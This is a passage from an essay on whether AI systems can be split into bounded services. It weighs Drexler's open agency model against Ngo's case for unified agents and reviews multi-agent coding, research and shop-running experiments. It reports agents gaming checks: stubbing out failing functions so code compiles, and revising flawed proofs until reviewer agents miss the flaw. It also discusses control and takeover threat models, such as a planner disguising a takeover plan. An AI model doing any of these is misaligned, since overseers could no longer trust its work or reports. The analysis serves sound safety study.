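The simplest alternative is to give one capable AI system the goal and let it write the plan, then either direct the components or do the work itself. That system then has the strategic model, the goal and the power to act, so this is the clearest case of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

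Its main attraction is that nobody has to divide up the work in advance. Ngo thinks many complex tasks don't separate into subtasks, and his example is the essay where he argues this. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and general background knowledge and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.

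He doesn't object to AI systems having modules, but he expects that requiring people to specify, or even understand, what each module does would be uncompetitive, because modules whose roles emerge from training usually work better. Without that requirement, he says, one could call each lobe of the brain a "service" and prove nothing about safety. Ngo adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build one system with all of them that picks up new tasks quickly.

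Drexler replies that a single system still has to do all the different jobs, because "hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." An agent with engineering skills, for example, must turn a client's wishes into a specification, propose designs and test them. He also thinks most fields of expertise have few direct links with one another. Organic synthesis has little to do with ancient Greek, so training one system on both at once should help little.

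Some researchers who know both positions expect the boundary between structured systems and single trained systems to keep moving. A structured system tends to work first on a given task because it needs less data and computing power. A single trained system overtakes it once there is enough of both, and by then people are using structured systems for something harder. On this view, the most ambitious projects at any moment would have visible parts, but a builder couldn't count on any particular project keeping them.

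Events since 2019 have partly supported both Drexler and Ngo. Drexler had pictured specialised systems doing specialised jobs, and he later acknowledged that large language models put broad ability into a single system more easily than he had expected. This supports Ngo's point about shared faculties. But developers usually give these models bounded roles and connect them to other models and tools, much as Drexler suggested.

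Unlike the other coordinators, a single planner that slightly misunderstands the goal carries the same error into its choice of plan, how it carries out the plan and its report on the results. Nobody else sees the plans it considered and rejected. The owner can compare results with expectations, but if a business's decisions take years to prove right or wrong, that comparison may come too late to help.

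### A planner built from parts

A builder can instead divide the planning itself. Drexler works this out for engineering design, which he treats as a typical planning task because it uses limited materials, time and money for a limited purpose. In his architecture, a person describes what they want in conversation, perhaps with sketches. One part of the system turns this into an informal description and another turns that into a formal specification, going back and forth with the person to refine the objectives.

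The core of the system then repeatedly generates a candidate design, simulates its performance, and scores the result against the objectives and constraints. A shared library stores good designs for reuse. Designs that pass a screening compete with others, and experience with the ones people build helps improve later designs.

Suppose the retailer wants a delivery depot, and the cycle produces four candidates:

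| Candidate | Cost | Average delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| A | £200,000 | 2.0 days |
| B | £260,000 | 1.2 days |
| C | £280,000 | 1.5 days |
| D | £400,000 | 0.9 days |

The system can discard C without information about the retailer's preferences, because B is both cheaper and faster. It can't choose among the other three, since each is better than the rest in some way. It therefore presents all three with their costs and benefits. Drexler recommends this approach because people's preferences often don't reduce to a single score.

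No part of this system has the job of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. The generator produces drawings, and the scorer produces numbers. Drexler expects pressure for efficiency to keep each part on its task, as in translation. He doesn't claim this solves everything. People can ask for things that turn out badly, and competition for customers can favour attractive but harmful designs, as it does with junk food.

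Designing a depot takes a project model and some physics, but someone first has to decide that the retailer should build one instead of paying couriers, which depends on what landlords, rivals and lenders are likely to do. In 2023 Drexler extended the same pattern to plans of this kind and called it the open agency model. Several AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and people choose with the help of AI advisers. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan as bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines, while monitors report problems so that people can revise it.

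The fullest recent statement is Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay from around the end of 2025 that draws together 27 articles he had written over two years. He argues that people should treat intelligence as a resource to organise, not a creature to negotiate with. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because animals without one left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they do tasks. Drexler accepts that a system that persistently pursues an unbounded goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but he denies that high capability requires such a goal. He says that a bounded task rewards using fewer resources.

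Drexler bases his model on how institutions handle large projects. In *Framework*, he points out that no single person understood everything about the spacecraft that reached the Moon, and no unified agent controlled the whole effort. This is a good example of the modest form of the reply to Carlsmith. It doesn't support the ambitious form, because politicians and administrators thought hard about budgets, rivals and public support. The goal was also bounded, since everyone could tell when astronauts had landed and come home.

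Drexler's open agency describes roles, and one general model could fill all of them. This makes it easy to build with present systems, but it weakens one of his arguments for its safety. He expects rival planners, critics and monitors to make collusion difficult because their jobs conflict. Copies of one model may share its blind spots, as repeated votes from one model did in the puzzle Pushkin and Abbé studied. A critic that makes the same mistake as the planner will approve the plan without any collusion. Using models from different developers for the two roles should help, though developers often train on similar data.

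### Keeping the strategic model away from the means

Researchers building on Drexler's work have described more exactly what a builder can separate. They list four features that an agent normally has: goals, the ability to act, planning, and situational awareness. Here situational awareness means understanding whatever parts of the world bear on the goals, which is broader than a system's grasp of its own situation. One person usually has all four, but people already divide them up in familiar ways:

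| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Ability to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client describes a problem to a coach, who suggests a plan | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| A doctor runs tests and recommends treatment at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| An employee builds a website from an employer's brief | Employer | Mostly employer | Employer chooses the job, employee solves problems within it | Employee |
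| A doctor treats a patient in a coma | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

A builder can do the same with AI systems, and the separation is useful even if one part has a full strategic model. Suppose the retailer's planner can model lenders, rivals and regulators as well as any executive, but can only write proposals. A purchasing component can spend up to £5,000 on goods from approved suppliers and has no information beyond its brief. The owner approves each plan, and a separate program turns the approved plan into purchase orders.

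If the planner concludes that the retailer should secretly buy its main competitor's supplier, it has to write that down, because the other parts act only on written instructions. The owner can then reject the plan or ask another system what is wrong with it. The purchasing component has money but no information about what a takeover would achieve. No single part has both an accurate picture of what power would do and the means to get it, which is the most dangerous combination.

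Most of this protection disappears if the purchasing component carries out whatever the planner writes, because the planner can then act through it as a person acts through a hired agent. The separation matters only if something between the two can block the planner's actions, such as a person, a spending limit or a list of forbidden actions. The planner also has to describe its plans honestly. A written plan is easier to inspect than the activity inside a neural network, but a planner could describe a takeover as a routine investment. Critics of open agency say builders would still need to examine the model's internal workings to rule this out.

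The separation also has drawbacks. A planner that can't act may be unable to learn what it needs to know, since the best way to find out how customers respond to a price is often to charge it. If the retailer lets the planner run small experiments, it gives the planner a limited ability to act. It may also be hard to train a skilled planner that has no goals of its own. People can plan for a purpose they don't share, as when they work out how a burglar would get into their house, but nobody has shown that training will reliably produce planners that do only this.

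### Curing cancer with services

Debate over how far separate services can be trusted with a broad goal has centred on medicine. Drexler responds to an example from the researcher Nate Soares, who imagined telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer without harming anyone. Soares worried that the instruction might not rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

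Drexler divides the research into separate jobs, one of which is choosing which projects to fund. AI systems assess each proposal on its technical merits and on how it would benefit or harm people. Human oversight of clinical treatment and of experiments on living subjects is part of the job, because laws and institutional rules already require it. AI systems can help by describing how each proposal would affect people and by predicting which proposals people would object to, so that human reviewers can look at those first. This doesn't require a complete definition of human welfare, just as machine translation doesn't require a formal definition of a good translation.

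Critics object that a bounded service can produce an unbounded plan. Suppose one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan to cure cancer, and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Both tasks are limited, but the one-hour limit doesn't restrict what the plan contains, so the plan could still include deceiving anyone who might stop it.

Defenders accept this but answer that the dangerous reasoning has at least moved from the planner into a document, which people can read, compare with other proposals and check against a model of what humans would approve of. Critics reply that a group in a hurry could remove those checks and train the planner to write for a machine instead of a human reader. Defenders hope that reading plans will be easy enough to become normal practice.

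Checking also takes time. One sympathetic reviewer of Drexler's report estimated that having people verify the subtasks might delay a cure for cancer by hours to months, compared with an agent that needed no approval. The reviewer thought most people would accept the delay but found the choice unsettlingly close, because people would die in the meantime and that would give someone a reason to skip the checks. The checks would still matter, because an unsupervised system might, for example, count freezing patients until medicine improved as success.

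Medicine is a favourable example for Drexler because ethics committees, regulators and hospitals already divide the relevant decisions among people with different interests, and AI services could fit into that structure. Most companies have nothing comparable for deciding whether to borrow money or undercut a rival, so the builder would have to create the oversight as well as the services.

### Who combines the services?

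Even with good services and oversight, something has to decide which services to use and how to combine them. Ngo thinks this coordinator is the weak point of Drexler's proposal. To combine services for an unfamiliar task, it would need to plan extremely well and understand the world broadly. It would also need to keep working until its longest plan was finished, so developers couldn't easily limit it to short, separate episodes as they can a translation system. If it had goals of its own, it could pursue them through all the services it directed.

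Defenders reply that broad understanding of the world doesn't make a system dangerous, since translation requires it too, and that developers could build the overseer out of bounded services. If the overseer misbehaved anyway, people could notice from the services it called on and limit the information it gave each one. Ngo expected this answer, and said the real disagreement would then be whether such a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

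The evidence on this is thin, but some of it supports Ngo. In the experiments with recursive language models, GPT-5.2 often split mathematics and computer science problems badly until someone gave it hints. Dividing up the oversight of an open-ended business is presumably harder. But human institutions run for decades while dividing decisions among boards, executives and departments whose members change.

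A more technical objection is that people get little control by choosing among proposals. Information theorists measure choices in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Picking one plan out of ten supplies about 3.3 bits. A two-page plan has about 6,000 characters, which a computer stores in 48,000 bits. Much of that is predictable from the first few sentences, but the plan still contains far more detail than the choice can settle. Even choosing the best of four billion plans would supply only 32 bits. Nearly everything in the final plan therefore comes from the system that wrote it.

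Giving feedback in rounds works better than making a single choice. An owner who reads 40 plans and picks one supplies about 5.3 bits of information. An owner who compares the same 40 plans in 20 pairs, with each answer used to improve the next pair, can supply 20 bits. Explaining what is wrong with a plan in a sentence or two supplies even more. Drexler's architecture allows all of this, since people can revise objectives and ask questions, so the objection applies mainly to relying on the final choice.

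The count also gives every choice equal weight, though some matter more than others. Rejecting a plan to take over a competitor counts as one bit, but it may matter more than every other detail in the document. People who choose among plans probably have good control over large, visible decisions and poor control over the hundreds of small assumptions that produced the options. A planner's strategic model would have most of its influence through those assumptions.

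Another criticism of open agency is that it doesn't explain how the system should acquire resources. A company using AI for marketing has to decide what to tell its customers, one using it for budgets has to decide which projects to fund, and a political party has to decide what to promise. Drexler's model specifies who proposes and who chooses in each case, but not how anyone would know the right answer. This criticism is in effect a request for the strategic model itself. Drexler can reply that planners, critics and human decision-makers would supply it between them, as they do in present institutions. That seems reasonable, but the system's safety then depends on how well those people and models understand power, and dividing up the roles doesn't reduce the need for that understanding.

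Critics also doubt that a system made of many parts would be as easy to redirect as Drexler suggests. Companies and governments are made up of people with limited roles, yet they can strongly resist changes to their goals. Each part of an AI system might behave well while the whole drifted towards something nobody chose. They add that a builder can also give a single agent deadlines, budgets and human approvals. Drexler replies to both points that separate roles make drift easier to see and correct, because the parts pass plans to each other in a readable form. A single agent with the same limits would give people fewer places to inspect its plans.

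This advantage lasts only while the parts remain distinct. If developers train the planner, critics and components together to get the best overall result, the messages between them may become more efficient and harder for people to read. Ngo expects the pressure for performance to prevail eventually, and thinks unified agents with unbounded goals will overtake systems of services once someone can build them. He still considers the services significantly less likely to cause a catastrophe. A builder who wants to keep the advantage has to give up some performance, for instance by training the parts separately and requiring all messages between the planner and the other parts to be in plain language.

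## AI agents that divide software and research projects

Since late 2025, companies and research groups have split projects lasting days or weeks among AI agents, which here means language models that use tools in a loop until they finish or something stops them. The projects include a web browser, a compiler and two research papers. In each case a builder would want to know who or what held the plan, and in what form. Most published accounts come from companies that sell the models or the tools and have little reason to publish their failures. A controlled experiment gives a firmer starting point, although its tasks were much smaller.

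### Central and decentralised teams compared

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results.
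- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another until they agree.
- In a hybrid team, there is an orchestrator, but the workers can also exchange some messages.

Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget. The researchers, who work at Google and MIT, ran 260 combinations of arrangement, model and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the six task sets:

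| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| Research on the web | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

The financial questions divided well. For a question about a merger, one agent could read the news and regulatory announcements, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. A single agent had to do all this in sequence and lacked the capacity to examine each part in depth. The Minecraft tasks divided badly. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third place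 the blocks and craft the wall. Because the computing budget was fixed, every message between agents left less for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also scored the complexity of each task set on a scale from 0 to 1, and the financial tasks scored 0.41 and the Minecraft tasks 0.42. The difference was in how much each step depended on the one before, as Simon's near-decomposability would predict. This suggests that a builder can't decide whether to use a team from a project's complexity alone.

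On the financial questions, a team with an orchestrator scored only about two percentage points higher than a team without one. Even independent agents, which never communicated, solved about 57% more of the questions than a single agent did. When a task divides naturally into parts, it may hardly matter whether any agent has the overall plan. The paper defines coordination as the "strategic direction of agent activities", but the orchestrator split tasks and monitored progress, which required only a model of the project.

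Kim and colleagues found that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. Teams failed at tasks only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures also didn't help to predict performance once they had allowed for other differences between the teams.

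On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, and they tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. The researchers' formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out combinations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The researchers used only 20 tasks per combination in software and in a sixth set of command-line tasks. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer among the best.

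### Equal agents and planners at Cursor

In January 2026 Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, described running hundreds of agents on one project. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the team at first thought a plan made in advance would be too rigid. The agents had equal status and shared a file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its own entry. A lock on the file stopped two agents from claiming the same task.

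Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got through about as much work as two or three. This can happen even if each agent needs the lock for only 40% of the time a task takes, because then no number of agents can work faster than two and a half agents that never wait.

The team then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's update only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This was more robust, but the agents now made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a hard problem or for making the whole product work. The file recorded which agent was doing what, but apparently no part of the system set priorities.

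Cursor's next design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and wrote tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker finished one task without coordinating with other workers or considering the big picture. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and if so, the next cycle started afresh. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared this design with the way Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses subagents.

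With this design, hundreds of workers spent nearly a week writing a web browser from scratch and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks replacing one of the toolkits used to build Cursor's own interface, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000. The result passed the company's automated checks but still needed careful review.

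These numbers measure how much the agents wrote, not how good it was, and Lin gives no figure for how many web pages the browser displays correctly. Fortune's (2026) article on the experiment isn't an independent check, because it drew on an interview with a Cursor engineer. Lin's account of the failed designs is probably more reliable than his account of the successful one, since a company gains little by inventing failures. He also admits that some agents ran for far too long and that the system needed regular fresh starts because agents drifted from their goals.

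Cursor's workers had narrow briefs, and its planners held the rest of the strategic picture. Lin adds that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1-Codex specifically for programming. This is one team's impression, but it is consistent with the idea that planning a software project takes broader ability than writing the code.

### A compiler with no lead agent

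*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a February 2026 experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used no planner or orchestrator and set no process for managing high-level goals.

Each agent worked in an endless loop. It started each session with no memory of earlier ones, read the project's notes, and claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name. When it finished, it merged its work with the other agents' work and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software made the second one choose again. Agents usually took whatever problem seemed the obvious next one.

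This worked because Carlini had put most of his effort into the tests. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one and treat the job as done when that test passed. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

Then the agents moved on to Linux, and the method failed. Compiling the core of an operating system is one giant task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then brought in GCC, an established compiler that already handled Linux correctly. For each attempt, a program compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the result worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC too.

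Suppose Linux had 2,000 files and the new compiler miscompiled 20 of them. An agent that used the new compiler on a random 100 files and GCC on the rest would find at least one faulty file about two times in three. If there was exactly one, the agent could find it in about seven rounds by halving the set each time. Two agents that had each found a random faulty file would be working on the same one only one time in 20. Using GCC this way split one large task into many small ones that agents could check separately. Some pairs of files worked alone but failed together, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

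After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in model costs, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor. However, the compiler relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own output was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Even with every optimisation turned on, the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with every optimisation turned off.

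Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before, and Carlini had to add stricter checks. This is a likely weakness of coordinating through tests, because an agent can pass its current test while making the whole program harder to change. Carlini gave some agents jobs that no failing test would have suggested, such as merging duplicated code or criticising the overall design. Chris Lattner, who has created several programming languages and compilers, reviewed the compiler and was generally impressed, but he thought that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code (summarised in Willison, 2026).

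In both Cursor's and Carlini's projects, agents without a leader made progress on easy, separate problems and got stuck on large ones. Cursor got past this with planners, and Carlini did it by finding a way to divide the large problem himself. Cursor's equal agents may have failed because they lacked tests like Carlini's, but comparing the projects can't establish this, because Cursor used more agents and different models to build a different kind of product.

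### Porting Bun to Rust

The third software project had the most complete plan. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript. Its 535,496 lines were written in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects much of the code that causes such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, translated the whole program in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is also a vendor's account.

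Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a guide. A group of agents then worked out how long the program needed each piece of stored data and put the answers in a second file, which other agents checked. Sumner read both files himself. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

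The work then ran through about 50 automated procedures that Sumner calls workflows. In a typical one, an agent translated a file, two more looked for errors in the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers worked separately from the translator because Sumner thought an agent would be biased towards accepting code it had written.

At each stage, the agents took their tasks from a list. The first was the list of old files. The second was the Rust compiler's list of about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents. The third was a list of failing tests, which fell from 972 test files to 23 in two days. Bun's tests contained over a million separate checks, and they worked on the new version too because they were written in TypeScript rather than Zig. With the guide and the lists, each agent had very little to decide, as with the two rules in the million-step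 puzzle.

Sumner still had to step in when the instructions allowed something he didn't want. Within minutes of starting, agents sharing the same copy of the code ran commands that disrupted one another's unfinished work, so he prohibited those commands. Later he asked for every part of the program to compile, and agents replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. This is the same mistake as in Dietterich's two rooms, where the robot could keep finishing its subtasks forever without reaching the goal. Sumner corrected it by changing what the reviewers had to reject.

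The project cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, but nobody tested this. He lists 19 known cases where something that used to work broke. In one, a check in the old code also performed a necessary step, but the equivalent Rust check runs only in test versions, so the version users received skipped that step. In another, an agent left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The translated code looked right line by line, and over a million checks missed both errors.

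In July, Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that hadn't yet come out, which independently supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already using the Rust version in its own product. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* emphasises that the job took intensive preparation and much more than a single instruction. A translation also starts with a finished program that shows what the result should do, which most projects lack.

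### Kosmos and its shared record

Research has no equivalent of Bun's test suite, so agents need another way to connect one step to the next. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name, made by Edison Scientific, that uses a shared record for this. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, such as finding out why cooling protects the brains of mice from injury. In each cycle, Kosmos runs up to ten tasks at once, some analysing the data and others searching published papers. It adds summaries of the results to a "structured world model" and uses that record to choose the next tasks. A run can last 12 hours and involves, on average, about 200 agent sessions, which together write 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

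As Mitchener and colleagues describe it, this "world model" is a record of findings about the data and the literature, which the system uses to decide which analysis to run next. It therefore combines a project model with scientific knowledge. It isn't a strategic model, because nothing in the description suggests that it covers the system's own resources or position.

Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports for accuracy and supported 79.4% of them. The rate was 85.5% for results of data analysis, 82.1% for claims about the literature, and 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together. The last figure is a rough estimate because it corresponds to only 11 of 19 statements. A typical finding in a Kosmos report rests on 25 claims, so about five would be wrong at the overall rate.

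Collaborating scientists estimated that a 20-cycle run of Kosmos did about six months of their work, and that the number of valuable findings grew in proportion to the number of cycles. The six-month figure is based on only seven estimates, from people working with the company. The paper's claims about the system's judgement are more cautious. Kosmos tended to mistake statistically significant results for scientifically valuable ones, and the researchers did not measure whether it had chosen the most useful analyses.

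People therefore did much of the steering. The researchers found that how they worded the objective and prepared the data affected what Kosmos investigated. In one project, they ran it for 35 cycles but preferred the more coherent account it had produced after the eighth, and they rewrote the titles and summaries themselves before generating the final report. But scientists couldn't intervene during a run, so if Kosmos started in an unhelpful direction, it would keep going.

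### Mathematicians and a project coordinator

Google's AI co-mathematician lets people intervene throughout a project. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a project coordinator, an AI agent that talks to the mathematician and proposes a research question and a list of goals. The coordinator waits for the mathematician to approve these, then assigns each goal to a workstream. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. All the agents store their work, including failed attempts, in a shared file system.

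The system also has rules that its agents can't override. An agent writing code can't mark it as finished until it passes its tests and a reviewer agent accepts the tests themselves. Every reviewer must approve a workstream's report. If the reviewers keep rejecting it, the coordinator tells the mathematician that the work is stuck and can ask for help. This design relies less than Cursor's on the planner's judgement of whether a job is finished.

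Marc Lackenby used the system on an unsolved problem in group theory, a branch of algebra. It began one workstream to prove the result and another to disprove it. Agents in one workstream found examples that seemed to point towards a disproof, then recognised that they didn't settle the question. A reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove the result instead, and the workstream changed direction. Another reviewer found a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw that its strategy was very clever, and knew how to fill the gap.

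The crucial change of direction came from a reviewer, not the coordinator that had set the task. The reviewer's job was to find mistakes, but it found a better route, and the workstream was free to take it. A system that allowed reviewers only to accept or reject would have lost the idea. The argument still needed Lackenby, who said the system works best when its user knows the area.

Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, gave the co-mathematician 48 very hard problems from Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, with no human help beyond the initial question. It solved 23, or 48%, the highest score of any system tested by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that most of its agents used, had scored 19%. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel workstreams, tools and reviews for the improvement, but some of it may have come from extra computing power, because Epoch normally sets a limit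 on it and set none for the co-mathematician.

When agents couldn't repair a flawed argument, they sometimes revised it until the reviewers no longer noticed the flaw. Zheng and colleagues call this rare, but it is a serious weakness in any system that treats agreement among its parts as proof that the work is sound. They also say that some mathematicians found the system much less useful than Lackenby did.

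### Research questions without a person to steer

The best independent test of whether agents can direct research themselves is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from a group led by researchers at Princeton. The group gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments and internet access. It could also use subagents and outside AI tools to review its drafts. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

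The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as real findings.

Both agents also gave up their most ambitious aims too early, within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. AI reviewers rejected the drafts in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The system had everything it needed to recognise the problem, but no part of it turned the criticism into a new plan. When the co-mathematician got stuck, a mathematician did this.

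The agents' use of money and time bears on the argument about power. The agents could see how much of their budget they had spent, and their instructions encouraged them to spend the rest. Each finished with more than half of the $3,000 and hours of time left, although its paper hadn't met its own standard. An agent that had used even a simple project model well would have spent more on experiments. A current language model can presumably explain why a researcher shouldn't return half a grant and submit a weak paper, but that knowledge didn't shape what the agents did in these runs. Carlsmith's definition depends on this difference between having a model and planning with it.

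Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, though they say newer models might do better. Other researchers have reported agents beating human experts at tasks with a fixed automatic score, such as training a small language model as fast as possible. The difference suggests that the agents' main weakness was deciding what to try and when to stop, not carrying out experiments.

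### Where the plan was

In all six projects something held a plan, although in the compiler project no single agent did:

| Project | How agents got their next task | What showed whether the work was good | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Planner agents wrote it | A judge agent | Chose the goal and redesigned the team |
| C compiler | They picked a failing test or program | Test suites and GCC | Wrote the tests and divided up Linux |
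| Bun in Rust | Workflows took it from a list | The old program's tests and reviewer agents | Approved the guide, corrected the process and accepted the result |
| Kosmos | The system chose it from a shared record | Scientists, afterwards | Set the objective and selected findings |
| AI co-mathematician | Coordinator agents assigned it | Reviewer agents and the mathematician | Approved goals and filled gaps |
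| Kirgis and colleagues' papers | The agent chose it | AI reviewers, then the papers' authors | Set the question and the budget |

The agents needed the least planning ability where a complete solution already existed. GCC could already compile Linux, and the old version of Bun already did everything the new one had to do. Programs could check the agents' work against this existing software, so no agent needed to understand the years of decisions behind it. This supports the idea that narrow components can do very large amounts of work, but it only applies when someone has already solved most of the problem.

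Where there was no such answer, a planner or a person made the plan. Cursor's agents made progress on the hard parts after planners took charge. The co-mathematician's users approved its goals and could change its direction. When Kirgis and colleagues left both jobs to the agent, it did the engineering well and the research badly. Recursive language models had a similar weakness on some problems when they had to find the right way to divide the work themselves.

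*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) places centralised and decentralised control at opposite ends of a range. At the centralised end, authority over the work stays in a controller, a hierarchy or a generated workflow. At the decentralised end, the overall shape of the work depends on many local decisions and on what each agent has kept from earlier work. The compiler project was nearest to the decentralised end, but Carlini had still decided what the tests would reward. A builder who finds no controller in a system should therefore look next at its tests and files, and at who wrote them.

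Some of the evidence doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Kim and colleagues' independent agents did well on financial questions without anything resembling a shared plan, though somebody had chosen the questions. The co-mathematician's reviewer found a new direction that wasn't in anybody's plan, so components that aren't responsible for a plan can still improve it.

### Project models and strategic decisions

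Nothing in these accounts shows an agent planning with a strategic model. The tasks, files and tests represented code, proofs, data and unfinished work, and didn't need to cover money, rivals or a shutdown. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ended its own loop when it ran a command that stopped every program of a certain kind, including the one running it. The agent was doing little to protect its continued operation, although the accident doesn't show that Claude knew nothing about how it was running.

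These accounts can't rule out that an agent held the strategic picture, because all the agents ran on general language models. Lin reports that workers didn't need to think about the big picture, and Carlini reports what his agents did, but neither tested what the models might have represented while they worked.

People had already made the decisions that required a strategic model. Sumner had to consider whether a company could go a year without improving its product for users, as such a rewrite usually required, and whether the existing crashes were doing more harm. He ruled out a year but decided that a week's trial was worth the risk. By the time the agents started, only a translation job remained, with a guide and a million checks.

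These projects support the modest form of the reply to Carlsmith quite strongly, since agents with small, well-defined jobs produced large and useful software. They are much weaker evidence for the ambitious form, because none of the systems had to earn the money it spent, win over a customer or respond to a competitor, and most had a goal that someone could tell had been met. Anthropic paid for the compiler whether or not anybody wanted one. A shop run by AI agents has to pay its suppliers from its sales, so it is a harder test of whether a project model is enough.

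## AI agents that run a business

Since 2025 the start-up Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop, a café and several radio stations. The agents had to find suppliers, set prices and attract customers, so their goals were open-ended, unlike the goal of translating a program into Rust. Nearly all the evidence comes from Andon Labs and Anthropic, its partner in the first trial. Both have reported many failures, probably because they ran the trials to find them.

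### One shopkeeper

In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put a single agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. For about a month, the agent, which staff called Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' employees restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

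The shop lost money. Its steepest loss came when Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When an employee pointed out that almost every customer qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes, then brought them back within days.

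Claudius could have avoided nearly all of these mistakes without a strategic model. A rule against selling below cost would have stopped it from selling the cubes at a loss, and a list of nearby sellers' prices would have fixed its Coke Zero pricing.

Claudius's picture of its own situation was also unreliable. Overnight on 31 March it claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Carlsmith's definition requires a fairly accurate model, and Claudius didn't have one that morning, even if it could have described itself correctly the day before. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

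### Adding a chief executive

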